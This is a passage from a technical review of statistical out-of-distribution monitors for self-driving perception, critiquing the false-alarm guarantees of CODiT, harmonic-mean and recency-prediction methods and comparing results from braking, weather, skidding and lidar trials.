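A developer can avoid modelling the correlation by running the monitor on normal drives that played no part in its design and recording its highest reading on each. If the alarm threshold is set to the highest of these readings from 99 drives, the chance of a false alarm on the next normal drive is at most 1%. This requires the drives to be exchangeable with one another, but the frames within each drive can be correlated in any way. The readings can come from any formula, such as a CUSUM or a sliding window, and need not form a martingale.

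Cai and Koutsoukos had 108 normal runs, which would have been enough for this, but they searched for values of δ and τ that kept the average detection delay below 25 frames and describe no separate runs for the search. Even with separate runs, the resulting limit would apply only to similar drives. A threshold set on seven-second braking manoeuvres gives no false-alarm limit for an hour in city traffic, which has far more frames in which the monitor's output could exceed the threshold.

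## Testing clips and whole drives instead of frames

A threshold set on whole drives works because separate drives can be exchangeable even when the frames within each one are not. The same reasoning can apply to p-values if the monitor counts a clip or a drive, rather than a frame, as one observation.

Testing clips instead of frames doesn't by itself make the units independent, because neighbouring clips from one drive share weather, road and traffic. Clips from different drives are much closer to independent, and a simulator can make them fully independent by drawing new settings for every drive. Real drives can still be correlated, for example when they were recorded on the same rainy afternoon.

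### One clip from each drive

CODiT scores a clip by how badly a network recognises a change to its timing. For their weather experiment, Kaur and colleagues recorded 33 clear-weather drives in CARLA, trained the network on 20 of them and kept 13 for calibration. The method works as follows:

1. Before deployment, the developer picks one random 16-frame clip from each of the 13 calibration drives, applies a random transformation to each clip and stores the 13 scores. Repeating this 20 times gives 20 calibration sets.
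2. On the road, the monitor applies a random transformation to the new clip and ranks its score among the first calibration set. It does the same with the other 19 sets, using a new random transformation each time, and gets 20 p-values.
3. The monitor combines the 20 p-values into one number and flags the clip if that number is below the chosen limit ε.

Kaur and colleagues use many transformations because an OOD clip might look normal under one by chance but is unlikely to look normal under all of them.

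The combination step is Fisher's method. If t is the product of n p-values, the combined value is

$$t\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{(-\ln t)^i}{i!}.$$

The combined value is the probability that n independent, uniform p-values have a product of t or less. For p-values of 0.1 and 0.2, the product is 0.02, so the combined value is 0.02 × (1 + 3.91), or about 0.098.

With 20 p-values and a limit of 5%, Fisher's method flags a clip when the geometric mean of the p-values is below about 0.248. This threshold is stricter than it looks, because the geometric mean of 20 independent p-values from a normal drive is usually close to 0.37. The threshold is correct only if the p-values are independent.

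### Why the p-values are not independent

Kaur and colleagues argue in their proof that the p-values are independent because the monitor draws the transformations and calibration clips independently in each round. However, all 20 rounds test the same clip, and if it comes from an unusual but normal drive, its p-values will tend to be small in every round. The rounds also share the 13 calibration drives, so if those drives happen to be easy for the network, every calibration set will have low scores.

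With only five transformations, each one comes up about four times in 20 rounds. Repeating a transformation gives the same score, apart from the effects of different shuffles and any randomness in the network. Much of the evidence that later rounds appear to add therefore comes from ranking the same score against other clips from the same drives.

If all 20 p-values were identical, Fisher's method would flag the clip whenever their common value was below 0.248. With 13 calibration drives, the possible p-values are 1/14, 2/14 and so on. The first three are below 0.248, so the false-alarm probability would be 3/14, or about 21%, instead of 5%.

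The small number of drives has the opposite effect when the p-values are independent. No p-value can fall below 1/14, so the p-values are slightly too large on average, and the excess adds up over 20 of them. At a 5% limit, the false-alarm probability would be only about 0.1%. The actual probability depends on how strongly the p-values are correlated, which the proof doesn't cover.

Fisher's method assumes the p-values are independent, so it can raise a false alarm on a normal drive when they are not. About one normal drive in 14 is stranger than all 13 calibration drives. If its clip ranks highest in every round, each p-value is 1/14, or about 0.071, which is too high to trigger a 5% alarm alone. Fisher's method combines these p-values into a value of about 8 in 100 million.

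No other way of combining the evidence can make up for having so few drives. Suppose a test limits false alarms to 5% for all exchangeable drives, and each of the 14 drives takes a turn as the new one. The 14 alarm probabilities can then add up to at most 14 × 5%, or 70%. Even if the test raises an alarm only for the strangest drive, it will detect that drive at most 70% of the time, however extreme the shift. With a 1% limit, the maximum is 14%.

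A valid version of CODiT could take one clip per drive, average the errors from all 20 transformations of that clip, and rank the averages, as in the remedy for the autoencoder's ten reconstructions. But the monitor would need at least 19 calibration drives to raise an alarm at a p-value of 5%, and at least 99 at 1%.

### What the guarantee covers on a moving car

Even with independent p-values, the theorem covers only a single clip, which must be drawn from a new normal drive in the same way as the calibration clips. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee for a sequence of clips would need an independent calibration set for each clip. They consider this too slow for real-time use, so they reuse the same 20 sets for every clip and expect the average false-alarm rate to match or even exceed the limit.

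The monitor also checks every clip in the drive, including 105 overlapping clips in a drive of 120 frames, while calibration uses randomly chosen clips. A 5% limit for a randomly chosen clip means that at most 5% of clips raise a flag, averaged over normal drives. The flags could still fall at the same point in every drive, such as the last second before the car stops. At 20 clips a second, a 5% limit allows an average of one flag a second.

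Kaur and colleagues checked the false-alarm rate on real drives without skidding, using five p-values per clip. With one clip from each of 14 calibration drives, the rate was far below every limit they tried, from 5% to 50%. They attribute this to the small calibration set, and a simple calculation supports that explanation. If the five p-values were independent and came in steps of 1/15, a 5% limit would give an actual false-alarm rate well under 1%.

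They then calibrated on every overlapping clip from 34 of their 48 normal drives, which gave about 862 scores. They tested the other 14 drives and repeated this with five random splits. The average false-alarm rate was now close to the limit. If the five p-values had been identical, the rate would have been about 16% at the 5% limit, so the p-values in these drives were probably less correlated than that.

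This evidence is useful, but the detector tested differs from the one in the theorem. Neighbouring calibration clips shared 15 of their 16 frames, so they were no longer independent. Each split had only 14 test drives, and all the splits reused the same 48 recordings. The check also provides little evidence about the limits below 5% that a driving monitor would need.

### The harmonic mean over six frames

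Yang and colleagues point out that Fisher's method requires independent p-values, which consecutive frames don't provide. Their monitor computes a p-value for each frame from its distance to the nearest stored image, then combines the last six with the harmonic mean:

$$\bar p=\frac{n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n}1/p_i}.$$

Small p-values dominate the harmonic mean. For example, five p-values of 0.5 and one of 0.01 give about 0.055. If all six p-values are equal, the harmonic mean is that same value, so a stationary car doesn't cause the inflation that occurs with Fisher's method.

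The monitor flags a window when the harmonic mean of its p-values is below a critical value, which is about 0.0094 for six frames and a 1% limit. This value comes from the Landau distribution, which approximates the average of many 1/p terms when the p-values are independent. If all six p-values were identical, the critical value would be exactly 0.01, so independence and perfect dependence give almost the same critical value. *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2020) studies combination rules for which the two cases agree.

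Agreement in these two cases doesn't prove that the rule works in general. Yang and colleagues rely on a 2019 paper by Daniel Wilson, who proposed the harmonic mean for combining dependent tests. Goeman, Rosenblatt and Nichols challenged the method in a published reply, partly over its assumption of independence. Chen and colleagues describe validity under mild dependence as asymptotic, meaning that it holds in the limit as thresholds shrink toward zero, which is a weaker claim than the exact bound in Yang and colleagues' theorem.

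Vovk and Wang derived the correction that holds under any form of dependence. For six p-values, it multiplies the harmonic mean by about 3.84. Without this correction, the false-alarm probability at Yang and colleagues' 1% setting could reach about 3.6%. That would require a very small p-value in one frame to coincide with moderately small ones in the others in specific proportions, which is unlikely in neighbouring video frames. The theorem is wrong as stated, but the possible error from combining the p-values is much smaller than with Fisher's method, which would flag about 11% of windows at the same limit if the six p-values in each window were identical.

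The calibration set is a bigger concern, because Yang and colleagues sampled its 1,000 frames from only about 20 drives, and their proof treats these frames and the new one as independent. If scores vary little within a drive, there is about a 1 in 21 chance that the frames of a new normal drive will all be stranger than every calibration frame. Each would then have a p-value of 1/1001, and the monitor would raise a false alarm. Yang and colleagues repeated the split into calibration and test drives ten times, and the share of flagged windows stayed within the limit on average. But an average over windows and splits can stay within the limit even if nearly every window in an occasional drive is flagged.

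A single odd frame can cause an alarm with the settings Yang and colleagues use, although they also say that the window prevents this. One frame that scores higher than all 1,000 calibration frames adds 1,001 to the sum of 1/p. If the other five p-values are 0.5, the harmonic mean is 6/1,011, or about 0.006, which is below the critical value. A frame that scores this high should appear about once every 50 seconds of normal video on average. The corrected rule would be safer, because three of the six frames would have to score this high to raise an alarm.

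### Combining p-values or bets under any dependence

Several rules for combining p-values are valid however the p-values depend on one another, including the two already described, which use the smallest p-value and the ordinary average. *MATCH* (2026), a statistics paper that merges p-values from repeated tests, also lists the geometric mean multiplied by e (about 2.72). The table compares the rules for six frames and a 1% limit. If all six frames are identical, the number in the second column is also the false-alarm probability.

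| Rule | Six equal p-values raise an alarm below | Valid under any dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 0.11 | no |
| Harmonic mean, Yang and colleagues | 0.0094 | no |
| Twice the average | 0.0050 | yes |
| Geometric mean times e | 0.0037 | yes |
| Harmonic mean times 3.84 | 0.0026 | yes |
| Six times the smallest | 0.0017 | yes |
| Average payoff of the power bet, ε = 0.5 | 0.000025 | yes |

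The rules rank differently when the p-values differ between frames. Twice the average p-value is small only if nearly every frame looks strange, but one strange frame can be enough to make six times the smallest p-value small. In *MATCH*'s simulations with 20 p-values, the rule based on the smallest p-value had more power than the harmonic mean.

The table doesn't account for the fact that CODiT's 20 p-values are exchangeable, since their order carries no information. *Valid and efficient possibilistic fusion* (2026) describes stronger rules for combining exchangeable p-values. These rules can't make up for a lack of calibration drives, because the 20 p-values are each at least 1/14 and together still only rank one new drive among 14.

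The last row of the table uses e-values. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis, such as the payoff of a fair bet. The average of several e-values is also an e-value, for the same reason that a monitor can safely average the payoffs from one frame's reconstructions. If the monitor raises an alarm when the average reaches 1/α, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most α. According to *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023), averaging is the best way to combine e-values into another e-value when their dependence is unknown.

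Averaging is safe because it doesn't accumulate evidence. Six payoffs of 10 average 10, but would multiply the wealth by a million if the bets were independent. With 1,000 calibration frames, the power bet in the table pays at most about 15.8, so no single window could reach an average of 100. A more aggressive bet that pays 100 when p is at most 0.01, and nothing otherwise, would raise an alarm if all six p-values were that small.

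Averaging is better used within a unit, and multiplication only across independent units. A monitor could average the betting scores from all 20 transformations of a clip, then multiply the averages from different drives. Each drive would then count as one bet, however many times the monitor had tested it.

Averaging can also make use of the frames that a spaced-out monitor skips. If frames ten apart are independent, the monitor could run ten martingales, one on frames 1, 11, 21 and so on, the next on frames 2, 12, 22 and so on, and average their wealth. With p-values of 0.05 after a shift, the average would rise from 1 to 100 in 57 frames, while a single spaced-out martingale would take 51 to 60. The extra frames hardly speed up the alarm, but they make its timing less dependent on where the shift begins.

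The average wealth isn't a martingale for someone who sees all the frames, because the frames in one sequence help predict the next frame in another. At any moment fixed in advance, the probability that it exceeds 100 is at most 1%, but Ville's inequality doesn't extend this bound to the whole drive.

### Learning to recognise newer drives

A martingale can also use whole drives instead of clips as its units. In *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022) take one random image from each episode (one complete run of a robot's task). They train a small neural network to predict which of two images came from the more recent episode. If nothing has changed over time, the network can do no better than chance.

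The developer divides the old episodes into three groups. The first is held out of training, the second contains earlier episodes and the third contains later ones. The network trains on pairs of one earlier and one later episode. After each new episode, the monitor pairs its image with a random one from the first group and has the network predict which is newer. The new image then joins the later group, and the network trains a little more.

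This approach does not need a fixed nonconformity score, so the network can learn to treat fog, which some scores miss, as a sign that footage is recent. The network can also keep learning after the shift begins.

If S is the number of correct answers after n episodes, the martingale is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S}}{\bigl((1+e)/2\bigr)^n}.$$

A correct answer multiplies the wealth by about 1.46 and a wrong one by about 0.54. These factors average 1, so the bet is fair if the network is guessing. Reaching the alarm threshold of 100 takes 13 episodes if every answer is correct, 15 with one mistake, and 18 with two.

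The martingale tends to grow only if the network's accuracy, q, is above 0.62, because log wealth changes by an average of q − 0.62 per episode. A network that answers correctly 60% of the time has clearly found a difference, but the martingale would still tend to shrink. With a smaller bet it would grow, but only by about 0.02 in log wealth per episode.

### A gap in the recency proof

Luo and colleagues prove correctly that each answer has a 50% chance of being right if the episodes are exchangeable. But they are wrong to claim that the wealth must be a martingale whenever the answers are exchangeable and have this property. For example, suppose a single coin toss decides whether all the answers are right or all are wrong. The answers are exchangeable and each has a 50% chance of being right, but the wealth passes 100 after 13 episodes half of the time.

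The martingale requires each answer to be a fair coin toss given all the earlier ones. Using each held-back image only once can achieve this, because then neither the new image nor its partner has influenced any earlier answer or the network's training. Swapping the two would leave the network and the earlier answers unchanged, so exchangeability makes both orders equally likely.

Reusing held-back images breaks this argument. If one of them looks especially old, the network may be right every time that image appears, even without a shift. Luo and colleagues pair each new episode with a random held-back image but don't say whether they discard it afterwards. A fixed calibration set causes the same problem, and a large supply of held-back episodes would avoid it.

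### Tests on a taxiing aircraft and a docking robot

Luo and colleagues tested the method in the X-Plane flight simulator on an aircraft that uses a camera to follow a runway's centreline. The training episodes took place between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., and the new ones followed in order as evening fell. Over 100 trials, the alarm came after an average of 14.45 evening episodes, close to the minimum of 13.

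They compared this with two conformal martingales. One used distances between raw images and took 161 episodes on average when it raised an alarm, but it missed the shift in 34 trials. The other used distances between features from a pretrained network, took about 37 episodes, and missed the shift once. The headline figure of detection up to 11 times as fast comes from the comparison with the raw-image version. The method was about 2.6 times as fast as the feature-based version.

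The average alarm corresponded to 5:12 pm for recency prediction, 5:30 for the feature-based martingale and 7:25 for the raw-image martingale. In a separate test, the aircraft's vision system consistently failed after about 6:20, so the first two methods gave a useful warning. The training data may have favoured recency prediction, because they ran from morning to afternoon and could teach the network how the light changes during the day. But recency prediction also detected a tilted camera in all 100 trials, after an average of 21.8 episodes, and those training images had no such trend.

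In 300 trials without a shift, the method raised two false alarms, or 0.67%. That is below the 1% limit, but a true rate of about 2% could also produce so few alarms.

The physical test used a robot that floats on a granite table and imitates a spacecraft docking. After each episode, the experimenters added a white strip to the docking target. The method raised an alarm at episode 21, nine episodes before the robot failed, while neither conformal martingale raised one before the failure.

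On small photographs, recency prediction detected nine of 15 kinds of corruption faster than both alternatives. But it needed about 316 images to detect JPEG compression, compared with 36 for the feature-based martingale. The network had to learn a very faint difference that the pretrained features already captured.

Each update took less than two seconds on a laptop. That would be far too slow for every video frame, but it is fast enough for an update after each complete drive.

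### The price of larger units

Larger units leave fewer observations for calibration. Yang and colleagues' light-rain recordings comprised 33 drives with 4,488 frames. The table shows how many calibration observations these recordings would provide if all of them were used, and how long six consecutive shifted units would last at 20 frames a second.

| Unit | Calibration units | Smallest p-value | Six shifted units |
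|---|---|---|---|
| Frame | 4,488 | 0.0002 | 0.3 seconds |
| Separate 16-frame clip | about 270 | about 0.004 | 4.8 seconds |
| Whole drive | 33 | 0.03 | six drives |

The frame row looks best only because it doesn't account for correlation between frames. The clip row is also too optimistic, since about eight clips come from each drive. Using one clip per drive would leave 33 clips.

A monitor that needs several drives to detect a shift can't stop the car in the braking example, because the car would hit the obstacle during the first rainy drive. Luo and colleagues intend their method for detecting gradual changes, such as a camera that deteriorates over weeks, and for deciding when the software needs an update, not for triggering a safety response within an episode. They suggest that a fleet could gather episodes faster by treating each robot's run as a separate episode. A thousand cars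 could supply 13 drives within minutes, but cars in the same city share weather, so their drives would not be independent.

A developer can keep the 1% false-alarm limit for whole drives, and still have the monitor raise an alarm during a drive, by setting the threshold on 99 additional normal drives of similar length. With CODiT, the developer would record the lowest Fisher value from each of these drives, and the monitor would raise an alarm as soon as a clip on a new drive had a Fisher value below all 99. The Fisher value would then serve only as a score, so the correlation between the 20 p-values would no longer matter.

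## Results of tests on driving data

The driving trials described here date from 2020 to 2024. Some use simulated drives, some use drives later altered by software, and a few use recordings from real vehicles. None of them uses the martingales that correct for a fixed calibration set, which appeared in 2026.

### Two hundred simulated braking runs

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 runs of their emergency-braking system. In each run, the rain setting started between 0 and 10, began to rise after 10 to 30 frames and levelled off after 90 to 110 frames. It never passed 20, the upper limit of the training data, in 108 normal runs, but did in the other 92. The stated slopes imply that the setting rose by at least 6 units even in the normal runs. If the slopes had been spread evenly over the stated range, about 155 runs would have passed 20, so gentle slopes were probably more common than steep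 ones.

Both monitors detected all 92 rainy runs at every published setting. In the table, N is the number of reconstructions per frame for the autoencoder and the window length for the SVDD monitor. The constant δ keeps the autoencoder's CUSUM low on normal drives.

| Monitor | N | δ | Alarm threshold | False alarms in 108 runs | Average delay, frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 |
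| Autoencoder | 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 |
| SVDD | 5 | – | 8 | 2 | 15.12 |
| SVDD | 5 | – | 9 | 1 | 20.85 |
| SVDD | 10 | – | 12 | 1 | 14.38 |
| SVDD | 10 | – | 14 | 0 | 17.78 |
| SVDD | 20 | – | 16 | 1 | 12.02 |
| SVDD | 20 | – | 17 | 0 | 13.29 |

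Six settings had no false alarms, and their average delays were between 13.3 and 19.8 frames, or 0.7 to 1 second. At its starting speed, the car would cover about 18 to 27 m in that time. The paper doesn't give the longest delay, which matters more than the average for a car that has only 100 m to stop.

The SVDD monitor detected the shift fastest with its longest window, which is surprising because a long window still contains many frames from before the shift. In these runs, the rain was already rising before it passed 20, so those earlier frames probably had fairly low p-values and contributed to the alarm.

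An alarm in a rainy run would also be false if it came before the rain setting passed 20. Each rainy run began with at least 30 frames of permitted rain, but the published false-alarm counts cover only the 108 normal runs.

### What no false alarms in 108 runs can prove

If the true probability of a false alarm is p per run, the probability of seeing none in 108 independent runs is $(1-p)^{108}$. This falls to 5% when

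$$p=1-0.05^{1/108}\approx 2.7\% .$$

The result is therefore compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a false alarm in up to 2.7% of runs. If a run lasts seven seconds, an hour contains about 514 runs, so the monitor could still raise about 14 false alarms an hour.

The limit is this weak because the 108 runs add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. A developer would need about 30 hours of driving without a false alarm, or about 15,400 runs, to show with the same confidence that false alarms occur at most once every ten hours. The corresponding limit for missed detections is 3.2%, based on no misses in 92 runs.

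Cai and Koutsoukos probably used the test runs to choose the thresholds, which could make these limits too optimistic. They searched for settings with short delays, and the only rainy runs they describe are the 92 test runs.

Choosing only the threshold this way does not affect the 2.7% limit on the false-alarm rate. If a developer sets the threshold at the highest reading from the 108 normal runs, the probability that the true false-alarm rate is above p is still $(1-p)^{108}$, and a higher threshold can only lower the rate. On average, the next normal run has about a 1 in 109 chance of exceeding that highest reading, which amounts to almost five false alarms an hour.

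Choosing between formulas weakens the limit on the false alarm rate, because one of them may suit the 108 runs by chance. The 12 published settings include eight combinations of monitor, N and δ. A limit that holds for all eight at once is about 4.6% per run, or 24 false alarms an hour, and a wider search would raise it. The reported delays are harder to interpret, because the search selected settings that gave short delays.

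### Other simulated shifts

Yang and colleagues tested their monitor, which compares each frame with stored images, on the same kind of braking run. They used 26 normal drives, 74 with heavy rain, and 27 each with fog, with snow, with growing darkness, and with a cyclist in place of the car ahead. They compared their monitor with Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder monitor and with Sundar and colleagues' β-VAE monitor, which scores single images by their latent variables.

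The stored-image monitor detected every shifted drive and raised no false alarms in the 26 normal drives. The autoencoder also detected every shifted drive but raised two false alarms. The β-VAE raised no false alarms but detected only the shift to darkness. Each cell gives the AUROC, where the paper reports one, followed by the average delay in frames.

| Shift | Stored images | Autoencoder | β-VAE |
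|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy rain | 0.972; 0.0 | 0.891; 0.0 | 0.480; missed all |
| Fog | 0.997; 0.07 | 0.955; 6.41 | 0.291; missed all |
| Snow | 1.000; 6.0 | 0.990; 1.29 | 0.992; missed all |
| Darkness | 0.975; 0.0 | 0.964; 0.11 | 0.975; 0.26 |
| Cyclist ahead | –; 0.0 | –; 0.85 | –; missed all |

There were no false alarms on the 26 normal drives, but that is too few drives to show that false alarms are rare. The 95% upper confidence limit on the false alarm rate is about 11% per drive, or roughly 60 false alarms an hour for drives of this length.

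The autoencoder monitor detected heavy rain with zero delay, although the same kind of monitor took 18 to 20 frames in Cai and Koutsoukos's earlier trial. They had trained theirs on rain settings from 0 to 20. Yang and colleagues trained on settings from 0 to 10, but still counted a drive as OOD only once it passed 20. A drive with rising rain therefore left the training range well before it counted as OOD. The alarm was probably already on by then, and an early alarm didn't count as false if the drive later became OOD. The autoencoder's lower threshold may also have shortened the delay, since it produced two false alarms as well.

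The opposite happens in snow, where the stored-image monitor is slower to detect the shift. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the monitor needing a complete window of six frames before it can raise an alarm. That requirement would produce an average delay of six frames only if the snowy drives counted as OOD from about the first frame.

The monitor detected all 74 heavy-rain drives with every window length tested and every false-alarm limit from 1% to 5%. Longer windows and stricter limits each reduced false alarms. These results support using a window, but they provide little evidence about weaker rain, where a stricter limit might cause misses.

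### Weather added by software

Kaur and colleagues tested CODiT on 27 clear-weather drives from the CARLA simulator and on altered copies of them. The image-editing software Automold gradually added rain, fog or snow, or darkened the picture. Each altered drive has the same road and traffic as its original, which makes the comparison clean. CODiT used 20 p-values per clip. They compared it with the autoencoder, the β-VAE monitor of Ramakrishna and colleagues, and the optical-flow monitor of Feng and colleagues.

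Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, the share of OOD clips caught and the average delay, measured in clips. According to the paper's text, the threshold let 95% of normal clips pass unflagged, but the heading over the shares gives 90%.

| Shift | Autoencoder | β-VAE | Optical flow | CODiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.536; 0%; none | 0.921; 81.0%; 0.15 | 0.842; 27.6%; 5.33 | 0.997; 98.6%; 0.15 |
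| Fog | 0.520; 2.3%; 33.05 | 0.410; 2.8%; 19.65 | 0.861; 28.0%; 5.37 | 0.997; 98.1%; 0 |
| Snow | 0.532; 0%; none | 0.975; 99.7%; 0.33 | 0.959; 78.2%; 0 | 0.967; 86.5%; 0 |
| Darkness | 0.509; 1.8%; 72.80 | 0.956; 71.9%; 4.07 | 0.751; 0.4%; 85.40 | 0.989; 94.6%; 1.41 |

CODiT had the highest AUROC on every test except snow, where the β-VAE had a slightly higher AUROC and detected many more clips. CODiT's weather results are strong for a score based on time order.

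The short delays are less impressive, because a monitor that flagged 5% of clips at random would let an average of 19 go by before its first flag. The β-VAE's delay in fog is about what chance would give, and the autoencoder's delays in fog and darkness are longer. CODiT's delays are far shorter than chance would give, but this threshold also allows about one false flag a second. A usable alarm would need a much stricter threshold, and the trial's results don't include delays for one.

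AUROC can also be misleading about how well a monitor works at a fixed threshold. The optical-flow monitor flagged only 0.4% of the dark clips, compared with 5% of the normal ones, even though its AUROC of 0.751 in darkness suggests that it was moderately useful.

It isn't clear how well these results would carry over to real weather. CODiT flagged the first foggy clip in every drive, when the fog should still have been thin. It may be very sensitive to fog, or it may have reacted to a side effect of the editing, since the normal drives were unedited. Similarly, if the software draws new rain streaks on each frame without matching them to the previous one, the clip flickers. A network that has learned how normal clips change over time could detect that flicker, which real rain might not cause.

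### Frozen cameras

Kaur and colleagues made frozen-camera drives from the same 27 clear drives by picking a random frame in each and repeating it until the end. CODiT did better than the optical-flow monitor, and both frame-by-frame monitors did poorly.

The drives were only a few seconds long, so the trial provides little evidence about false alarms while a car is standing still. Measuring those would require normal drives with many long stops.

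### Why the same baseline scores so differently

The β-VAE appears to work very well in one paper, with an AUROC of 0.975 on snow, and to fail in the other, where it missed all 74 heavy-rain drives. Much of this contrast arises because these results are for different shifts and use different measures. AUROC values for the same shift are mostly similar across the two papers for the β-VAE but differ for the autoencoder.

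| Shift | β-VAE, Kaur and colleagues | β-VAE, Yang and colleagues | Autoencoder, Kaur and colleagues | Autoencoder, Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Fog | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Snow | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 |
| Darkness | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.51 | 0.96 |

In both papers, the β-VAE separated snow and darkness well, and fog lowered its score. The alarm threshold caused the missed snow drives in the second paper.

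The studies' only real disagreement about the β-VAE is over rain, most likely because they defined normal weather differently. Kaur and colleagues trained on drives in clear weather, so any rain was new, while Yang and colleagues' monitors had to distinguish heavy rain from light rain. A network that has learned to represent light rain may represent heavier rain without unusual values in its latent variables.

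Two other differences could have contributed. Automold generated the rain in the first trial, and CARLA generated it in the second. The β-VAE monitor by Ramakrishna and colleagues ranks its scores against a calibration set and accumulates evidence over time, whereas the one by Sundar and colleagues evaluates single images.

Kaur and colleagues found that the autoencoder performed close to chance on all four shifts, including darkness. The choice of normal weather can't easily explain this, because darkness should be new to a network trained in either clear weather or light daytime rain. The problem looks more like the monitor's setup than reconstruction error itself.

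The CUSUM is one possible cause, because its reading is exactly zero whenever the recent evidence is weak. If δ was too large for the new data, most normal and OOD clips would have had the same reading of zero, and ties pull the AUROC towards 0.5. A separate test of false alarms fits this explanation, since the autoencoder flagged far fewer normal clips than the chosen limit allowed. For that test, Kaur and colleagues calibrated the monitors on all clips from 27 clear drives, about 2,800 clips, and tested them on 13 other drives, repeating this with five random splits. CODiT's average false alarm rate was close to the limit, while the β-VAE's rate varied more between splits as the limit rose. The autoencoder's low rate could have other causes, though, and the published results don't identify which is correct.

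Counting drives instead of clips also changes a monitor's measured performance. A monitor that catches 5% of the clips in a rainy drive scores poorly per clip, but it may well raise at least one alarm during the drive, which counts as a successful detection. The measured false alarm rate also rises, because a single flagged clip makes a whole normal drive count as a false alarm.

Ramakrishna and colleagues propose judging a detector by its lowest recall for any one feature, such as rain or brightness, but their printed definitions swap recall and precision. Recall normally means the share of shifts that a detector catches, and precision the share of its alarms that are correct. A lowest recall calculated from the printed formula would therefore ignore missed shifts. The swap does not affect the F1-score they also use, which combines the two measures and treats them alike.

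### Skidding cars on real video

The skidding trial used real footage. Kaur and colleagues split 72 recordings of cars driving straight into 24 for training, 14 for calibration and 34 for testing, and added 100 recordings of cars drifting. CODiT again did better than the optical-flow monitor, at clip lengths of 16, 18 and 20 frames. Its AUROC was 0.91 with five p-values per clip and rose with more p-values.

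A normal clip looks stranger than a drifting one about one time in eleven, which is far too often for an alarm on a moving car.

The drifting clips also come from different recordings than the straight ones, so the road, the camera position or the light may differ. Any of these differences can raise CODiT's score. A monitor that scores single frames would have been a useful control, because if it also separated the two groups, something other than the skid would have to be involved. Kaur and colleagues tested such monitors on frozen cameras and on weather, but on the skids they compared CODiT only with optical flow.

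Real scenery doesn't guarantee real shifts, either, since the rain that Feng and colleagues added to the nuScenes drives was artificial.

### Lidar on a small real car

Yang and colleagues also tested their monitor on a real car, about a tenth of normal size, that steered around an L-shaped track using lidar, which measures distances by timing reflected light. The car's steering networks were trained in a simulator, where they never crashed. On the real track, shiny walls deflected some of the light, so the scan showed open space where there was a wall.

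Nobody had labeled which scans contained such reflections, so Yang and colleagues checked whether an alarm came before a crash. They used 8 drives for training and 10 drives (4,000 scans) for calibration, then tested the monitors on 236 drives. The text reports 55 crashes, but the published percentages are consistent only with 56. The counts below are calculated from those percentages.

| Monitor | Crashes predicted, of 56 | Crash-free drives flagged, of 180 | Average warning, time steps |
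|---|---|---|---|
| 41 stored scans, window of 10 | 48 | 27 | 22.7 |
| 24 stored scans, window of 10 | 51 | 35 | 24.5 |
| 24 stored scans, window of 20 | 42 | 10 | 13.7 |
| Autoencoder | 48 | 173 | 120 |
| β-VAE | 55 | 178 | 130 |

The autoencoder and the β-VAE flagged almost every drive. Their long warning times before crashes are therefore of little use, since their alarms went off early in nearly every drive. The stored-scan monitor was much more selective, but the version with the fewest false alarms gave no warning, or gave it too late, in a quarter of the crashes.

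Yang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of about 18% for their best setting, which they define as the share of flagged drives that did not end in a crash. The setting flagged only 10 of the 180 crash-free drives, or 5.6%. They chose it after comparing results on the test drives, so it might do worse on new drives.

The conformal guarantee has little bearing on these counts. It limits false alarms on scans like those in the calibration set, whereas the test scans came from a real car and contained reflections that the simulator lacked. A flagged drive without a crash may have contained a real shift that did no harm. Even if the real scans had matched the simulated ones, a limit of 0.1% per window would have allowed an average of 0.4 false flags in a 400-window drive.

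### Run times

In the braking system, a monitor has 50 milliseconds per frame. The figure for CODiT assumes that p-values are calculated one after another and that each takes about 3 milliseconds, the time Kaur and colleagues measured.

| Monitor | Time per decision, ms | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| SVDD | 2.2 | Cai and Koutsoukos |
| Autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 18.7 | Cai and Koutsoukos |
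| Autoencoder, 10 reconstructions | 37.4 | Cai and Koutsoukos |
| Autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 75.2 | Cai and Koutsoukos |
| CODiT, 5 p-values | about 15 | Kaur and colleagues |
| CODiT, 20 p-values | about 60 | Kaur and colleagues |
| 141 stored images | 19.2 | Yang and colleagues |
| Autoencoder | 56.0 | Yang and colleagues |
| β-VAE | 106.8 | Yang and colleagues |

Each reconstruction takes about 3.75 milliseconds, so no more than 13 fit between two frames. With 20 per frame, the monitor falls behind by 25 milliseconds each frame. Unlike a simulator, a car can't wait for the monitor to catch up, so after two seconds of video the monitor would be one second late, which is longer than the average detection delay in the braking trial. It could keep up by checking only every second frame, but the published delays for this setting come from runs that used every frame.

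CODiT is also too slow with 20 p-values, the number used for its weather results. Processing several altered copies of a clip at once might make it fast enough, but Kaur and colleagues report that running time grows in proportion to the number of p-values. Using five would be fast enough but less accurate.

These times depend on the hardware. Cai and Koutsoukos used a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, whereas a car's computer would also have to run the driving software. Ramakrishna and colleagues designed their monitor for vehicles with limited computing power and typical intervals of 50 to 100 milliseconds between images. The β-VAE timing in the table comes from the version by Sundar and colleagues, so it doesn't show whether the monitor by Ramakrishna and colleagues would run within that interval.

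The SVDD monitor is the only one in the table that ran faster than the distance network it monitored (3.9 milliseconds). It also had the shortest delay of any setting without false alarms in the 200 braking runs. Of the two 2020 monitors from Cai and Koutsoukos, both later papers used only the slower autoencoder version as a baseline, so their comparisons don't show whether the newer monitors improve on the better SVDD version.

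## Whether a detected shift endangers the vehicle

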